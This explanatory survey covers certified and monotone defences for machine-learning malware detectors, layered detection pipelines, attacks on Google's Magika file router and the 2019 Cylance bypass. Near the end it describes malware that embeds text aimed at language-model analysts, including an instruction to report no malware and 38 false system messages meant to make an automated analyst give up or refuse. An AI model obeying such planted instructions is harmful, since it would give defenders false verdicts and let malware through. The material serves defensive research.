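Smoothing is the most common way to get a certificate. The system classifies many partial or altered copies of a file and takes a vote, and a wide enough margin proves that a limited change cannot alter the result. If the copies are random, the proof holds only with high probability. De-randomised smoothing uses a fixed set of pieces instead, so the defender can count the votes exactly. Researchers first developed it for images, and Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted it to Windows programs in *DRSM*. They cut each file into consecutive segments and trained MalConv, a network that takes raw bytes, to classify one segment at a time.

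Suppose a file has 20 segments, of which 14 vote malicious and 6 vote benign. The network sees each segment separately, so a change to one cannot affect the votes of the others. In the worst case, every segment the attacker touches switches from malicious to benign:

| Segments touched | Malicious votes | Benign votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 11 |

A change that affects three segments cannot reverse the majority, but one that affects four can force a tie. Saha and colleagues count a tie as malware, so an attacker would have to affect a fifth segment to evade their classifier.

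An attacker who overwrites *p* consecutive bytes touches at most Δ = ⌈*p*/*w*⌉ + 1 segments of *w* bytes each. The extra 1 is there because the overwritten stretch may start partway through a segment. Each switched vote narrows the margin by two, so with *m* malicious and *b* benign votes, the malware verdict is safe if

*m* ≥ *b* + 2Δ.

In the example this holds up to Δ = 4. With segments of 512 bytes, an attacker who rewrote any 1,536 consecutive bytes of this 10-kilobyte file would still be detected. Separate edits reach the limit much faster, because each has its own Δ and the defender must add them. Three two-byte edits in different places count as six segments, which exceeds the limit of four.

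Saha and colleagues tried six segment sizes on a two-megabyte input. For each size, they certified the files against a change no longer than one segment. Such a change can overlap at most two segments.

| Segments | Longest change covered | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% |
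| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Ordinary MalConv, which offers no certificate, was 98.6% accurate. With four segments, only a unanimous vote is safe, which explains the low figure in the first row. Accuracy on unaltered files falls as the segments shrink, because a short segment is less likely to contain clear evidence of malware. Certified accuracy rises partly because the task gets easier, since the certificate covers shorter changes when the segments are shorter.

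### Inserted content

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to inserted content. An insertion near the start of a file shifts all later bytes, which would change every later segment. To prevent this, Gibert and colleagues first pad the file's header and each of its sections to a whole number of segments, so that an insertion between two sections leaves the other segments unchanged. New segments can add benign votes but cannot remove malicious ones, so they require only *m* ≥ *b* + Δ.

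This condition is one vote too weak in some cases. Suppose the last segment of the 20-segment file votes malicious and has a little unused space, and the attacker appends seven segments' worth of bytes. Δ is 8 and the condition holds, since 14 = 6 + 8. But the first appended bytes fill the unused space, so that segment's vote may change to benign, and the rest take up seven new segments that may all vote benign. The vote is then 13 malicious to 14 benign, and the malware passes. Requiring a margin of Δ + 1 repairs the proof, and the extra vote hardly matters for a file with hundreds of segments.

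They tested the method on BODMAS, a public collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020, using the 77,102 files of up to one megabyte. The newest files served as the test set. With 512-byte segments, MalConv's accuracy on unaltered files was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary version. Certified accuracy depended on the size of the change relative to the file:

| Size of the change | Overwritten bytes | Inserted bytes |
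|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | – | 43.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

The drop to zero occurs because an attacker who controls half of the segments can outvote the rest, however good the classifier is. These figures are much higher than those of Saha and colleagues, but the two studies used different files and very different segment sizes, so the gap may not be due to a better method.

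Gibert and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to disguise 500 malicious files with inserted and appended bytes. Ordinary MalConv caught 33.0% of the altered files, and the voting version caught 85.2%. The certificate guaranteed a detection rate of at least 81.6%, so a better search using the same changes could have lowered the voting version's rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Voting increased the time per file from 0.013 to 0.054 seconds on a CPU, but the difference was negligible on a GPU.

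### Voting over random copies

Huang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also covers edits scattered through a file. They measure change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. Their system makes about a thousand copies of each file, deletes every byte of each copy with probability *q*, and takes a vote. If a share μ of the copies votes for the winning class, and the two classes need equal shares to win, the label cannot change within an edit distance of

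*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log *q*⌋.

The system estimates μ from a sample and uses a cautious lower value, so the certificate holds with high probability but not with certainty.

MalConv reached a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. By the formula, even if every copy votes the same way, a radius of 128 requires a deletion probability *q* of at least 0.995, so each copy keeps about one byte in 200. Surprisingly, a classifier can still recognise malware from what remains. The guarantee is small compared with real attacks, which often add thousands of bytes, but it holds wherever in the file the 128 edits are.

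Gibert and colleagues found that random deletion was much less robust to their attacks than voting over segments. However, they deleted only 3% of the bytes. The formula gives a radius of zero at that rate, so their comparison did not test random deletion at a rate that provides a useful guarantee.

### Smoothing over features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) applied smoothing to features instead of bytes. The system divides the 2,381 EMBER features of each Windows file into groups of about 50 and makes 50 copies of the file's feature vector. In each copy, it sets a fifth of the groups to zero and adds random noise, with standard deviation σ = 0.3, to a tenth of the remaining features. A model built from decision trees classifies each copy, and the file receives the majority label.

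From the share of copies that vote for the winner, Giri and colleagues compute a cautious lower estimate *p* at 99.9% confidence. They then certify every feature vector within a straight-line distance of

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, *p* is about 0.78 and *R* is about 0.23.

This formula comes from earlier work on images, and its proof requires that every input value receive noise. Here most features receive none. Consider a model that flags a file if one feature is no greater than zero, and a malicious file in which that feature is exactly zero. The feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies, becomes zero in 20% and receives noise in 8%. The model therefore flags about 96% of the copies, or 48 out of 50, and the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. But if an attacker raises the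 feature by a millionth, the model no longer flags the 72% of copies that keep the file's own value, and the file is classified as benign. Decision trees compare features with thresholds this way, so the published radius is not a valid guarantee.

Even a valid radius would cover very little, since a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a radius of at most about 0.3. EMBER's features include file size in bytes, and Giri and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, adding a single byte to the file moves the feature vector by at least 1, well outside the certified region.

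The measured results are good but do not test the guarantee. Giri and colleagues used 26,452 malicious files and a collection of benign ones, and held back a fifth of the data for testing. The smoothed model was 99.81% accurate on unaltered files, against 99.75% for an unsmoothed model of the same kind. They plot a certified radius for each altered file but give no certified accuracy. When they rewrote the malware's instructions with a program that preserves its behaviour, the unsmoothed model still caught 99.80% of it, so smoothing could improve detection very little. The models differed clearly only when they also disturbed the features at random. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the unsmoothed model caught 84.1% of the malware and the smoothed model 99.6%, but the smoothed model had trained on similar disturbances and no attacker had chosen these. Classifying 50 copies of every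 file also takes more computation, but they report no timings.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

Smoothing limits how much an attacker can change. A monotone classifier instead protects against one kind of change, the addition of content, in any amount. If *f* is the malice score, the condition is

*f*(**x**) ≤ *f*(**x**′) whenever no feature of **x**′ is smaller than in **x**.

Padding a program with benign material then cannot help the attacker, provided that the padding never lowers a feature.

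The toy detector from the section on evasion, whose score is 1.2D − 0.8E + 0.5F − 1, breaks this condition because each extra E call lowers the score. Setting the weight of E to zero makes the detector monotone, and the attack that added three E calls no longer works. But the detector can no longer use E calls as evidence that a program is harmless. A benign program that calls D once and E twice now gets a malware probability of 0.55 instead of 0.20, which triggers a false alarm. Retraining would adjust the other weights, but no monotone model can lower a program's score because a feature is present.

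The guarantee also depends on the features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector. One uses any classifier on features that the attacker can hardly change, and the other uses a monotone classifier on features that the attacker can only increase. The number of times a program makes a call is a feature of the second kind, but n-gram counts are not, because an inserted call can break up existing runs. An extra call could therefore still fool a monotone classifier trained on the AICS data. Averages and proportions can also decrease when calls are added. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after a suitable transformation of its features. Their framework, ERDALT, learns such a transformation together with the classifier.

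A linear model is monotone if none of its weights is negative. For decision trees, the training software can reject any split that would make the score fall as a feature rises. In an ordinary neural network, every layer needs non-negative weights, because a negative weight in an early layer can make an added feature lower an input to the last layer.

Added content can lower the malware probability even in a network with no negative weights, if the network has separate scores for malware and benign software. Softmax turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, so the malware probability falls when the added content raises the benign score more than the malware score. Gibert and colleagues report this fault in a non-negative version of MalConv that the organisers of an evasion competition had provided.

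### Monotone multiple-instance learning

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole bag of items and one malicious item makes the bag malicious. Here the bag is an app and the items are text strings describing its features, such as permissions and API calls.

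A general-purpose language model, which Herzog and colleagues leave unchanged, turns each string into a list of numbers. A small network φ then reduces this list to 200 non-negative values. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value that any string in the app produced:

*r*ⱼ = max φⱼ(*s*), over all strings *s* in the app.

The malice score is a weighted sum of these maxima, Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ + *b*, with every *w*ⱼ positive. Suppose there are only two positions, with weights 2 and 1, and an app has two strings with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The maxima are 0.9 and 0.6, which give 2.4 before the constant *b*. A harmless string with values (0.1, 0.3) changes neither maximum. A string with a larger value could only raise the score. For an app with strings *S* and any added strings *o*, therefore,

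*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*).

Only the final weights need a constraint, because adding strings cannot lower the maximum the model takes over them. The network φ can therefore have negative weights and learn complicated patterns within each string. With the same constraint on the final layer of DeepDrebin, an ordinary network, a white-box attack still evaded it every time. DeepDrebin adds up the contributions of all features before that layer, so they can cancel.

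Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance over the last 30 months. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps, and the strongest attack was white-box. No attack succeeded against any fully monotone detector, as the proof guarantees, so the table mainly shows how much the monotonicity constraint reduces detection performance.

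| Type of detector | F1, unconstrained | White-box attack success, unconstrained | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 0.305 | 100% | 0.236 |
| Decision trees | 0.381 | 100% | 0.239 |
| Ordinary network (DeepDrebin) | 0.375 | 100% | 0.131 |
| Maximum over strings (MalSets) | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.384 |

MalSets lost a fifth of its F1 score, the smallest relative loss of the four, and its monotone version was slightly better than three well-known unconstrained designs. The other monotone detectors performed poorly. About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malware, so a rule that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 0.17, which is higher than monotone DeepDrebin's score.

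MalSets does better partly because it can read every string. The other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000 features, and about 75% of strings in the test period fell outside it. The list matters especially for a monotone detector. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one plus others, its score must be at least as high, so the detector can't catch the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found this conflict for 32% of the malware with the fixed list, but only 3% with all strings.

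They compare detectors by F1 rather than by detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which makes the results hard to apply to a product. An F1 of 0.384 could mean catching 24% of the malware with no false alarms, or catching 38% and wrongly flagging 6.5% of benign apps, which no vendor would accept. Earlier methods also lost performance. Herzog and colleagues report that the monotone decision trees Incer and colleagues proposed for Windows programs in 2018 lost about 13% of their detection rate. In Saha and colleagues' tests, the non-negative version of MalConv was 88.4% accurate, about ten percentage points below the ordinary version.

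Whether the monotone constraint is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Without attacks, the unconstrained version of MalSets had an F1 of 0.481, compared with 0.384 for the monotone version. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 0.367 when the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates, and to 0.303 when the attacker also tried to keep those apps from being chosen for labelling. The monotone version's F1 stayed at 0.384 under both attacks. However, its guarantee does not cover poisoning, because an attacker could corrupt the training data by adding malicious-looking features to benign apps.

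### Removal, rewriting and the meaning of distance

Monotonicity gives no protection when the attacker removes features. In the monotone toy detector, a malicious program that makes call D twice and call F once has a malware probability of 0.87. If its author replaces the two D calls with another way of doing the same thing, the probability falls to 0.38 and the program passes. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model and describe removing malicious features from working malware as an open problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider deletion often easy for an attacker, so in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* they trained their classifiers to resist both insertions and deletions.

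Packing, a common way to modify malware, removes many static features at once, which a monotone detector's guarantee does not cover. It also rewrites most of the file's bytes, which is more than voting over segments can certify.

A defence may also help against attacks its guarantee does not cover. Saha and colleagues tested one such attack, which moves blocks of code around the file. It succeeded 89.5% of the time against ordinary MalConv, but only about 1% to 42% of the time against the voting versions. They think this is because the moved code is spread over several segments and so changes few votes. This is test evidence rather than proof, and an attacker who planned the changes around the segments might do better.

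The limits in these certificates are also only loosely related to what a program does. Compiling the same source code with different settings can change most of a file's bytes without changing its behaviour, while changing a single byte can disable a program or alter its execution path. Huang and colleagues use edit distance to approximate the attacker's effort, reasoning that many attacks make a series of small edits. They can also count whole machine instructions instead of bytes, which is closer to how attackers edit code but still does not measure behaviour.

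For benign files, this mismatch can make a certificate harmful. Suppose that all 20 segments of a legitimate program vote benign and an attacker inserts five segments of malicious code. The vote is still 20 to 5 for benign, so the label stays the same, as the certificate guaranteed, even though the file is now malicious. Huang and colleagues let the defender require a larger share of votes before a file is labelled benign, which would catch more of these programs but raise more false alarms. A detector like MalSets is better suited to malware hidden in a large legitimate program, because the surrounding harmless content cannot lower the detector's score.

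## Layered detection pipelines and production systems

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a single model. A commercial detector usually checks files in stages, first with signatures, then with a static model, and then with a dynamic model for files still in doubt. Vendors keep the details secret, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, infer this order from what Microsoft, Kaspersky and CrowdStrike have published about their products.

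A detection chain runs its fastest steps first. In the chain that Ponte and colleagues built, matching signatures took hundredths of a second per file and extracting static features took about 0.26 seconds. Running the program in an emulator, which imitates enough of Windows to record the program's behaviour, took about 8.1 seconds. Few people would accept an eight-second wait for every program they open, so a detector uses the emulator only for files that the faster levels cannot classify. An early level can therefore end the analysis before the later ones start, unlike in DeepArmour, where all three models voted on every file.

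### What a test of one model leaves out

In the simplest chain, a file passes only if every level misses it. Suppose that altered malware evades the static model 60% of the time. If signatures miss half of those files, and the dynamic model misses half of the rest, then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15% of the malware gets through. Testing the static model alone would therefore give an evasion rate four times that of the whole product.

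Such a test can also make the product look safer than it is. Some chains let an early level release a file as harmless or choose which model examines it next. An attacker who fools that level does not need to fool the others. A dynamic model that recognises 95% of altered malware cannot detect files that never reach it. As Ponte and colleagues point out, an attacker can also concentrate on the files that get past the whole chain, even if most do not.

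The same research group had already found that the levels interact in unexpected ways. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) tested a chain of signatures, two static models and a dynamic model against malware altered by inserting content that never runs. The chain resisted these attacks better than a static model did, mainly because the inserted bytes happened to match signatures that the original malware had not matched. Dynamic analysis helped less than expected, partly because the insertions moved other content to new memory addresses, which slightly changed the recorded behaviour. The attacks also happened to evade some signatures that applied only to files below a certain size, because the insertions made the files too large.

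A production system must also return an answer for files that crash its analysis tools. SLIFER passes such a file to the next level and labels it benign if no level can analyse it. Treating these files as malicious would have caused far more false alarms. The policy is reasonable for ordinary files, but it gives attackers a reason to look for malware that the tools cannot parse.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, measured how much signatures contribute on their own. About 2,700 public rules caught 23% of the malware in one test set and 34% in a later one, while wrongly flagging about 0.9% to 1% of benign files. Unlike a model, a signature has no threshold that a vendor can raise, so the rules set a minimum false positive rate for the whole chain, whatever model comes after them.

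They then disguised malware with sections copied from benign programs. Adding more sections reduced detection or left it unchanged up to a point, after which detection rose again because one of the donor programs contained strings that a rule associates with malware. The rule had an exception for the complete program, but the exception did not cover fragments of it in other files. An attacker could hardly have predicted this by scanning the donor program, which triggered no alarm.

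### OBELISK and the two-threshold rule

For the 2026 study, Ponte and colleagues built OBELISK, a three-level chain whose code is public. The first level has 236 signatures from public collections. The team discarded every signature that flagged a benign file in the training data, to avoid the false alarms of the earlier study. This level also immediately accepts 2,648 known Windows system files. The second level is a set of decision trees that use EMBER features. The third is Nebula, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that classifies the emulator's report on what a program did.

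A chain that stops only when a level raises an alarm wastes most of its time on harmless software, because every benign program has to go through the emulator. OBELISK avoids this with two thresholds. If *p* is the static model's estimate of the probability that a file is malware, then

- the file passes as benign if *p* ≤ δ,
- the system flags it as malware if *p* ≥ 1 − δ,
- the file goes to the dynamic model if *p* lies in between.

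The value of δ decides how sure the static model must be to have the last word. The team tried twelve values, three of which are shown here:

| δ | Passes as benign | Goes to the emulator | Flagged as malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | *p* up to 0.0001 | between the two | *p* from 0.9999 |
| 0.0032 | *p* up to 0.0032 | between the two | *p* from 0.9968 |
| 0.0373 | *p* up to 0.0373 | between the two | *p* from 0.9627 |

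Suppose an attacker lowers the static model's malware probability for a malicious file to 0.02. With either of the smaller values of δ, the file still goes to the emulator, but with the largest it passes as harmless. However, a small δ also sends a malicious file with a probability of 0.99 to the dynamic model, whose answer is final. If that model makes a mistake, the pipeline releases a file that the static model rated as almost certainly malicious.

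The same thresholds can reduce the training data. If signatures and the static model settle most files, the dynamic model could learn only from the files that would actually reach it. The team compared four designs:

| Design | Thresholds on the static model | Static model's training data | Dynamic model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 reports |
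| OBV1 | Two | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 reports |
| OBV2 | Two | 79,319 files that the first level left unsettled | All 67,611 reports |
| OBV3 | Two | The same 79,319 files | 3,373 to 59,461 reports on files in doubt |

With twelve values of δ for each of the last three designs, plus the standard chain, this makes 37 configurations.

### Speed and detection without an attack

The test set had 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign files, and the team set each configuration to a false positive rate of about 1%. OBV3 with the largest δ was the fastest to train and among the fastest in use, and it still detected about 96% of the malware. The standard chain took more than four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the other configurations.

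Emulation takes up nearly all the training time. At 8.1 seconds per file, producing 67,611 reports takes about 152 hours, while producing 3,373 takes less than eight. In the configurations with two thresholds, the static model classified about 80% of the test files without emulation.

Sending more files to the emulator also made detection worse. The dynamic model is less accurate than the static one, even though it uses behaviour recorded while the program runs, so relying on it for more files adds errors. Its lower accuracy may be due more to this emulator and model than to dynamic analysis in general. A full virtual machine records richer behaviour but needs more computing resources.

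The 96% is probably somewhat optimistic. The team chose the thresholds using the test files themselves, whereas a vendor must choose them before new files arrive. They also left out files that the tools failed to process. A false positive rate of 1% is also high for a product. In the earlier example of 100,000 files, it would mean about 1,000 false alarms for 96 detections.

### Four attackers with increasing knowledge

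To test the chain under attack, the team took 100 malicious files from each of seven types, such as ransomware, keyloggers and Trojans, for a total of 700. The attacks either inserted content from benign programs or appended data to the file. Four imagined attackers used them, each with different knowledge of the system:

| Attacker | Knows | Prepares the attack against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the system's components | A public model trained on EMBER |
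| 2 | The signatures | The public model and the real signatures |
| 3 | The static model, but not its thresholds | The real static model |
| 4 | The signatures and the static model, but not its thresholds | Both real components |

These assumptions are realistic for many products, because vendors often install signatures and static models on the customer's machine and run dynamic analysis on their own servers. A stolen model would give the third attacker what it needs.

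Each attacker had several ways to alter a file, and the team counted the file as evading detection if any of them worked.

In the standard chain, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks by attackers 1 and 3, who did not know them. Against attackers 2 and 4, who did, they stopped about 25%. So an attacker who had the exact static model but not the signatures still lost most files to the cheapest part of the chain. (The percentages refer to files stopped at the first level. Later levels caught some of the others.)

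Much of the 75% probably came from rules matching content that the attack inserted, rather than the malware itself. The first level correctly classified about 13% of the unaltered test files. If nearly all of those files were malware, the signatures recognised about 28% of the malicious files, close to the 25% that remained once attackers avoided inserting anything that matched a rule. The extra protection against uninformed attackers therefore looks accidental, as in SLIFER, where copied content exposed the attack. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of files have different mixes of malware.

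A vendor can't rely on that accident lasting. OBELISK's rules come from public collections, and an attacker who can examine a product's rules can learn what to leave out. A private rule set that changes often would be harder to avoid, but the study did not test one.

### Why the fastest configuration was easy to evade

The standard chain was the most robust configuration against nearly every attacker and tied with others against attacker 3. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, and OBV3 was the weakest. Its fastest configuration, which had 96% detection on clean data, had two faults.

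The first fault was its large δ. A file skipped the dynamic model if the static model's estimate was below 0.037, so an attacker who got under that threshold defeated the entire system. The second fault was the dynamic model, which was trained on only 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the attacks that passed the first two levels. Even the dynamic models trained on all the reports helped only modestly.

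OBV1 and OBV2 did best with δ values of about 0.003 to 0.005, and OBV3 with 0.003, rather than with the smallest values. This may be because, at the smallest values, the weaker dynamic model determines the final verdict on many files that the static model scores as almost certainly malicious. With δ at 0.003, OBV3's average detection rate on attacked files was less than ten percentage points below the standard chain's. Ponte and colleagues recommend this version to operators with no overriding constraint, and the standard chain to those who can tolerate several seconds per file.

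Across OBELISK's 37 configurations, all of which include signatures, training on less data weakened the defence. This seems to contradict the group's 2025 study, which found that training a static model only on files the signatures had missed was associated with better robustness. But that study compared a model trained this way and paired with signatures to an ordinary model without them, so the signatures could account for the gain.

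The attacks also slowed the system, even when they failed. Inserted content makes a file larger, so extracting its features takes longer. A file that gets past the first two levels needs several seconds of emulation, even if the dynamic model catches it. An attacker could perhaps overload the emulator by sending enough of these files, a possibility Ponte and colleagues leave to later work. For a product that normally classifies 80% of files with the static model, even a moderate rise in the share that needs emulation would add a lot of computation.

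### What the OBELISK attacks did not cover

All the attacks targeted the static part of the system and left the behaviour that the emulator records unchanged. Digregorio and colleagues had shown that altered Windows programs can evade a dynamic classifier, but Ponte and colleagues explain that the available tools for such attacks were unpublished, outdated or limited to feature vectors. They also did not measure the effect of packing, though their malware collection includes some packed files.

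None of the attacks used the full chain's output to improve its files. The attackers prepared the files against the first levels, then submitted them to the full system. With 500 attempts per file at 8.1 seconds each, attacking the whole chain could take more than an hour per file, or about 33 days for all 700 on one machine, and the team had 37 configurations to test. A criminal who needs only a few working files would need much less time. An attack optimised against the whole chain should do at least as well as these, so the measured robustness is an upper limit on the chain's actual robustness.

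### A file sent to the wrong scanner

A chain can also fail when an early level sends a file to the wrong scanner. Gmail first checks attachments against signatures, then uses file-type classifiers to route each one to a suitable scanner, such as one for malicious PDFs or one for scripts. One of these classifiers is Magika, a neural network that Google has released as open source. Google reports that Magika sends 11% more files to specialised document scanners than the previous rules did.

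Magika identifies a file's type, and that label determines which malware scanner receives the file. It does not judge whether the file is dangerous, but if it mislabels a malicious PDF, the file goes to a scanner that looks for a different kind of malware. The PDF scanner never receives the file, so its accuracy makes no difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, therefore tests attacks on Magika rather than on the malware scanners.

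Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, which makes it fast but gives each of those bytes a large influence. The public and production versions had identical parameters at the time, so the researchers could compute the attack with full knowledge of the production model. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes per file made Magika misclassify about 90%. Many of those changes would have made the file unreadable.

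The researchers then changed only bytes they could alter without breaking the file, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word, Excel and JavaScript. Under this limit, changing 13 bytes gave a success rate of 90%, and with more changes every attack succeeded. Office documents needed the most changes. Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of what Magika reads, and a far smaller share of a file several megabytes long.

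The researchers also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect and, with Gmail's permission, sent it between two accounts they controlled. Gmail delivered it. This confirms that the weakness could affect the complete service, but a test with one file does not measure the success rate. Gmail also uses file extensions to route or block attachments. This simple check was a useful layer of defense because the attack worked only on a file without its normal extension, which some computers would be unable to open.

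### Hardening Magika

Nasr and colleagues replaced the public parameters with private ones, trained from a different random starting point. The success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes fell from about 90% to 35%. The benefit shrank when the attacker trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Changing the network's design had a similar result.

They also tried keeping secret which parts of the file the private model reads. An attacker could narrow down the possibilities by sending test files, or train many substitute models that read different parts. With enough substitutes, the success rate rose above 90% again. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when training allowed ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it allowed fifteen. In a service that handles billions of emails a day, even a drop of two percentage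 points would misroute many attachments.

The secret-based defence described in the section on cleaning the input worked best. It scrambles each block of 16 bytes with a secret key before classification, using one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Full encryption uses at least ten rounds and would destroy the patterns that the network needs. One round preserves enough of them for the network to learn file types from the scrambled bytes, but an attacker without the key cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. An attacker could use substitute models to cover the possible secret reading positions, but there are far too many possible keys to cover in the same way.

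An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with different keys needed to change 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Google deployed the hardened model in Gmail, and the production version no longer matches the public one.

The defence mainly removes the advantage that the public model had given attackers. Fifty bytes are not much of an obstacle in themselves, since an attacker can freely change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes in most common formats. Nasr and colleagues accept these limits. They wanted to stop the router from being the weakest part of the system, not to make it impossible to fool.

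### The Cylance bypass of 2019

A similar problem became public in July 2019 in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on a neural network. The Australian security company Skylight reported that appending certain strings from a video game to known malware made the product accept it. The strings exploited the product's exemption for certain programs. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the method worked on more than 83% of the 384 malicious files Skylight tested.

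The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), vulnerability note VU#489481, gives the reported bypass rate as about 85%. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. According to the note, the difference is unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The attacker did not have to rewrite the malware, or even have its source code.

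Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, when Skylight disclosed it publicly without prior warning, and had begun distributing a patch by 21 July. The company added tampering checks to the feature-extraction software, trained the model to detect when a few features had an outsized influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It said the problem was fully fixed.

Cylance also objected to calling the attack universal, because it got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The objection is fair in principle, since another component might have stopped the malware when it ran. But neither SecurityWeek nor the vulnerability note reports how many of the altered files the other components caught, so how much protection customers still had is hard to know.

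The CERT Coordination Center was less confident about the patch. It expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for manipulation. It advised customers to scan files at other points, such as the mail server or web proxy, and told vendors to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. OBELISK's results support that advice, although signatures lose much of their value when attackers know them.

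### How often attackers target the model

Researchers found the weaknesses in Cylance and Magika, but nobody appears to have measured how often criminals look for such weaknesses.

The best-known claim, that real attackers don't compute gradients, comes from a 2023 paper of that name by Apruzzese and colleagues. Two works on network intrusion detection rely on it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this finding and adds Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, are more practical. Nasr and colleagues also knew of very few real cases in 2025, which they attribute mainly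 to attackers usually having an easier way to reach the same goal.

This evidence concerns only attacks that compute gradients. Attackers did not need gradients to use the Cylance bypass, and they do not need them to try variants of a file until a scanner accepts one. The evidence is also limited to what defenders can see, and they are least likely to see the attacks that succeed. Even when an analyst finds malware padded with benign content, they may be unable to tell whether its author tested it against a particular model, copied the idea, or added the content for another reason.

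Packing is easier to count, though the counts vary widely. In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues found labels for specific packers on 99,235 files, about 6% of the malicious ones. The true share is probably higher, because the labels come from antivirus products' names for the files, which often omit the packer. Packing is rare in macOS malware. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) identified 610 packed samples in a large collection, or 1.36%, and found almost none of the advanced packers common on Windows.

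Packing can defeat a static model even if the attacker is not trying to evade machine learning. It can also mislead the model during training. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) points out that malicious files in training sets are packed much more often than benign ones, so a classifier may learn to recognise packing instead of harmful behaviour. Such a classifier would tend to flag legitimate packed software and miss unpacked malware.

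EMBER2024 also shows that real malware can evade detection without any sign of an attack on the model. Over 64 weeks, Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that at least five unrelated products detected in a later scan. A standard classifier's area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 on ordinary malware to 0.572 on these files.

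Class imbalance explains part of that fall. The ordinary test had as many malicious files as benign ones, whereas the harder test had about 48 benign files for each malicious one, which lowers precision even if the model is equally good. But the same classifier scored 0.899 on malware from families missing from its training data, with an even smaller proportion of malicious files. The undetected files were therefore harder to classify than malware that was merely unfamiliar. They may have been packed, newly written or deliberately tested against scanners, but which of these applies cannot be determined from the dataset.

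The clearest recent evidence of attackers targeting a model involves language models rather than malware classifiers. Some analysts now use language models to examine suspicious programs, and malware authors have begun to include text meant to influence these models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first publicly documented example, a Windows program that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The program seemed to be an unfinished prototype, and its instruction to report no malware failed against both OpenAI models the researchers tried.

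A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a far more capable program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 false system messages, apparently intended to make an automated analyst give up or refuse the task. SentinelLABS lists two other cases from software supply-chain attacks, but gives no success rate for any of the three. A month after the macOS program first appeared on VirusTotal, the static engines there still did not detect it. Apple's built-in protection did, using a signature that matched that exact file's hash.

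## Language-model agents that analyse malware

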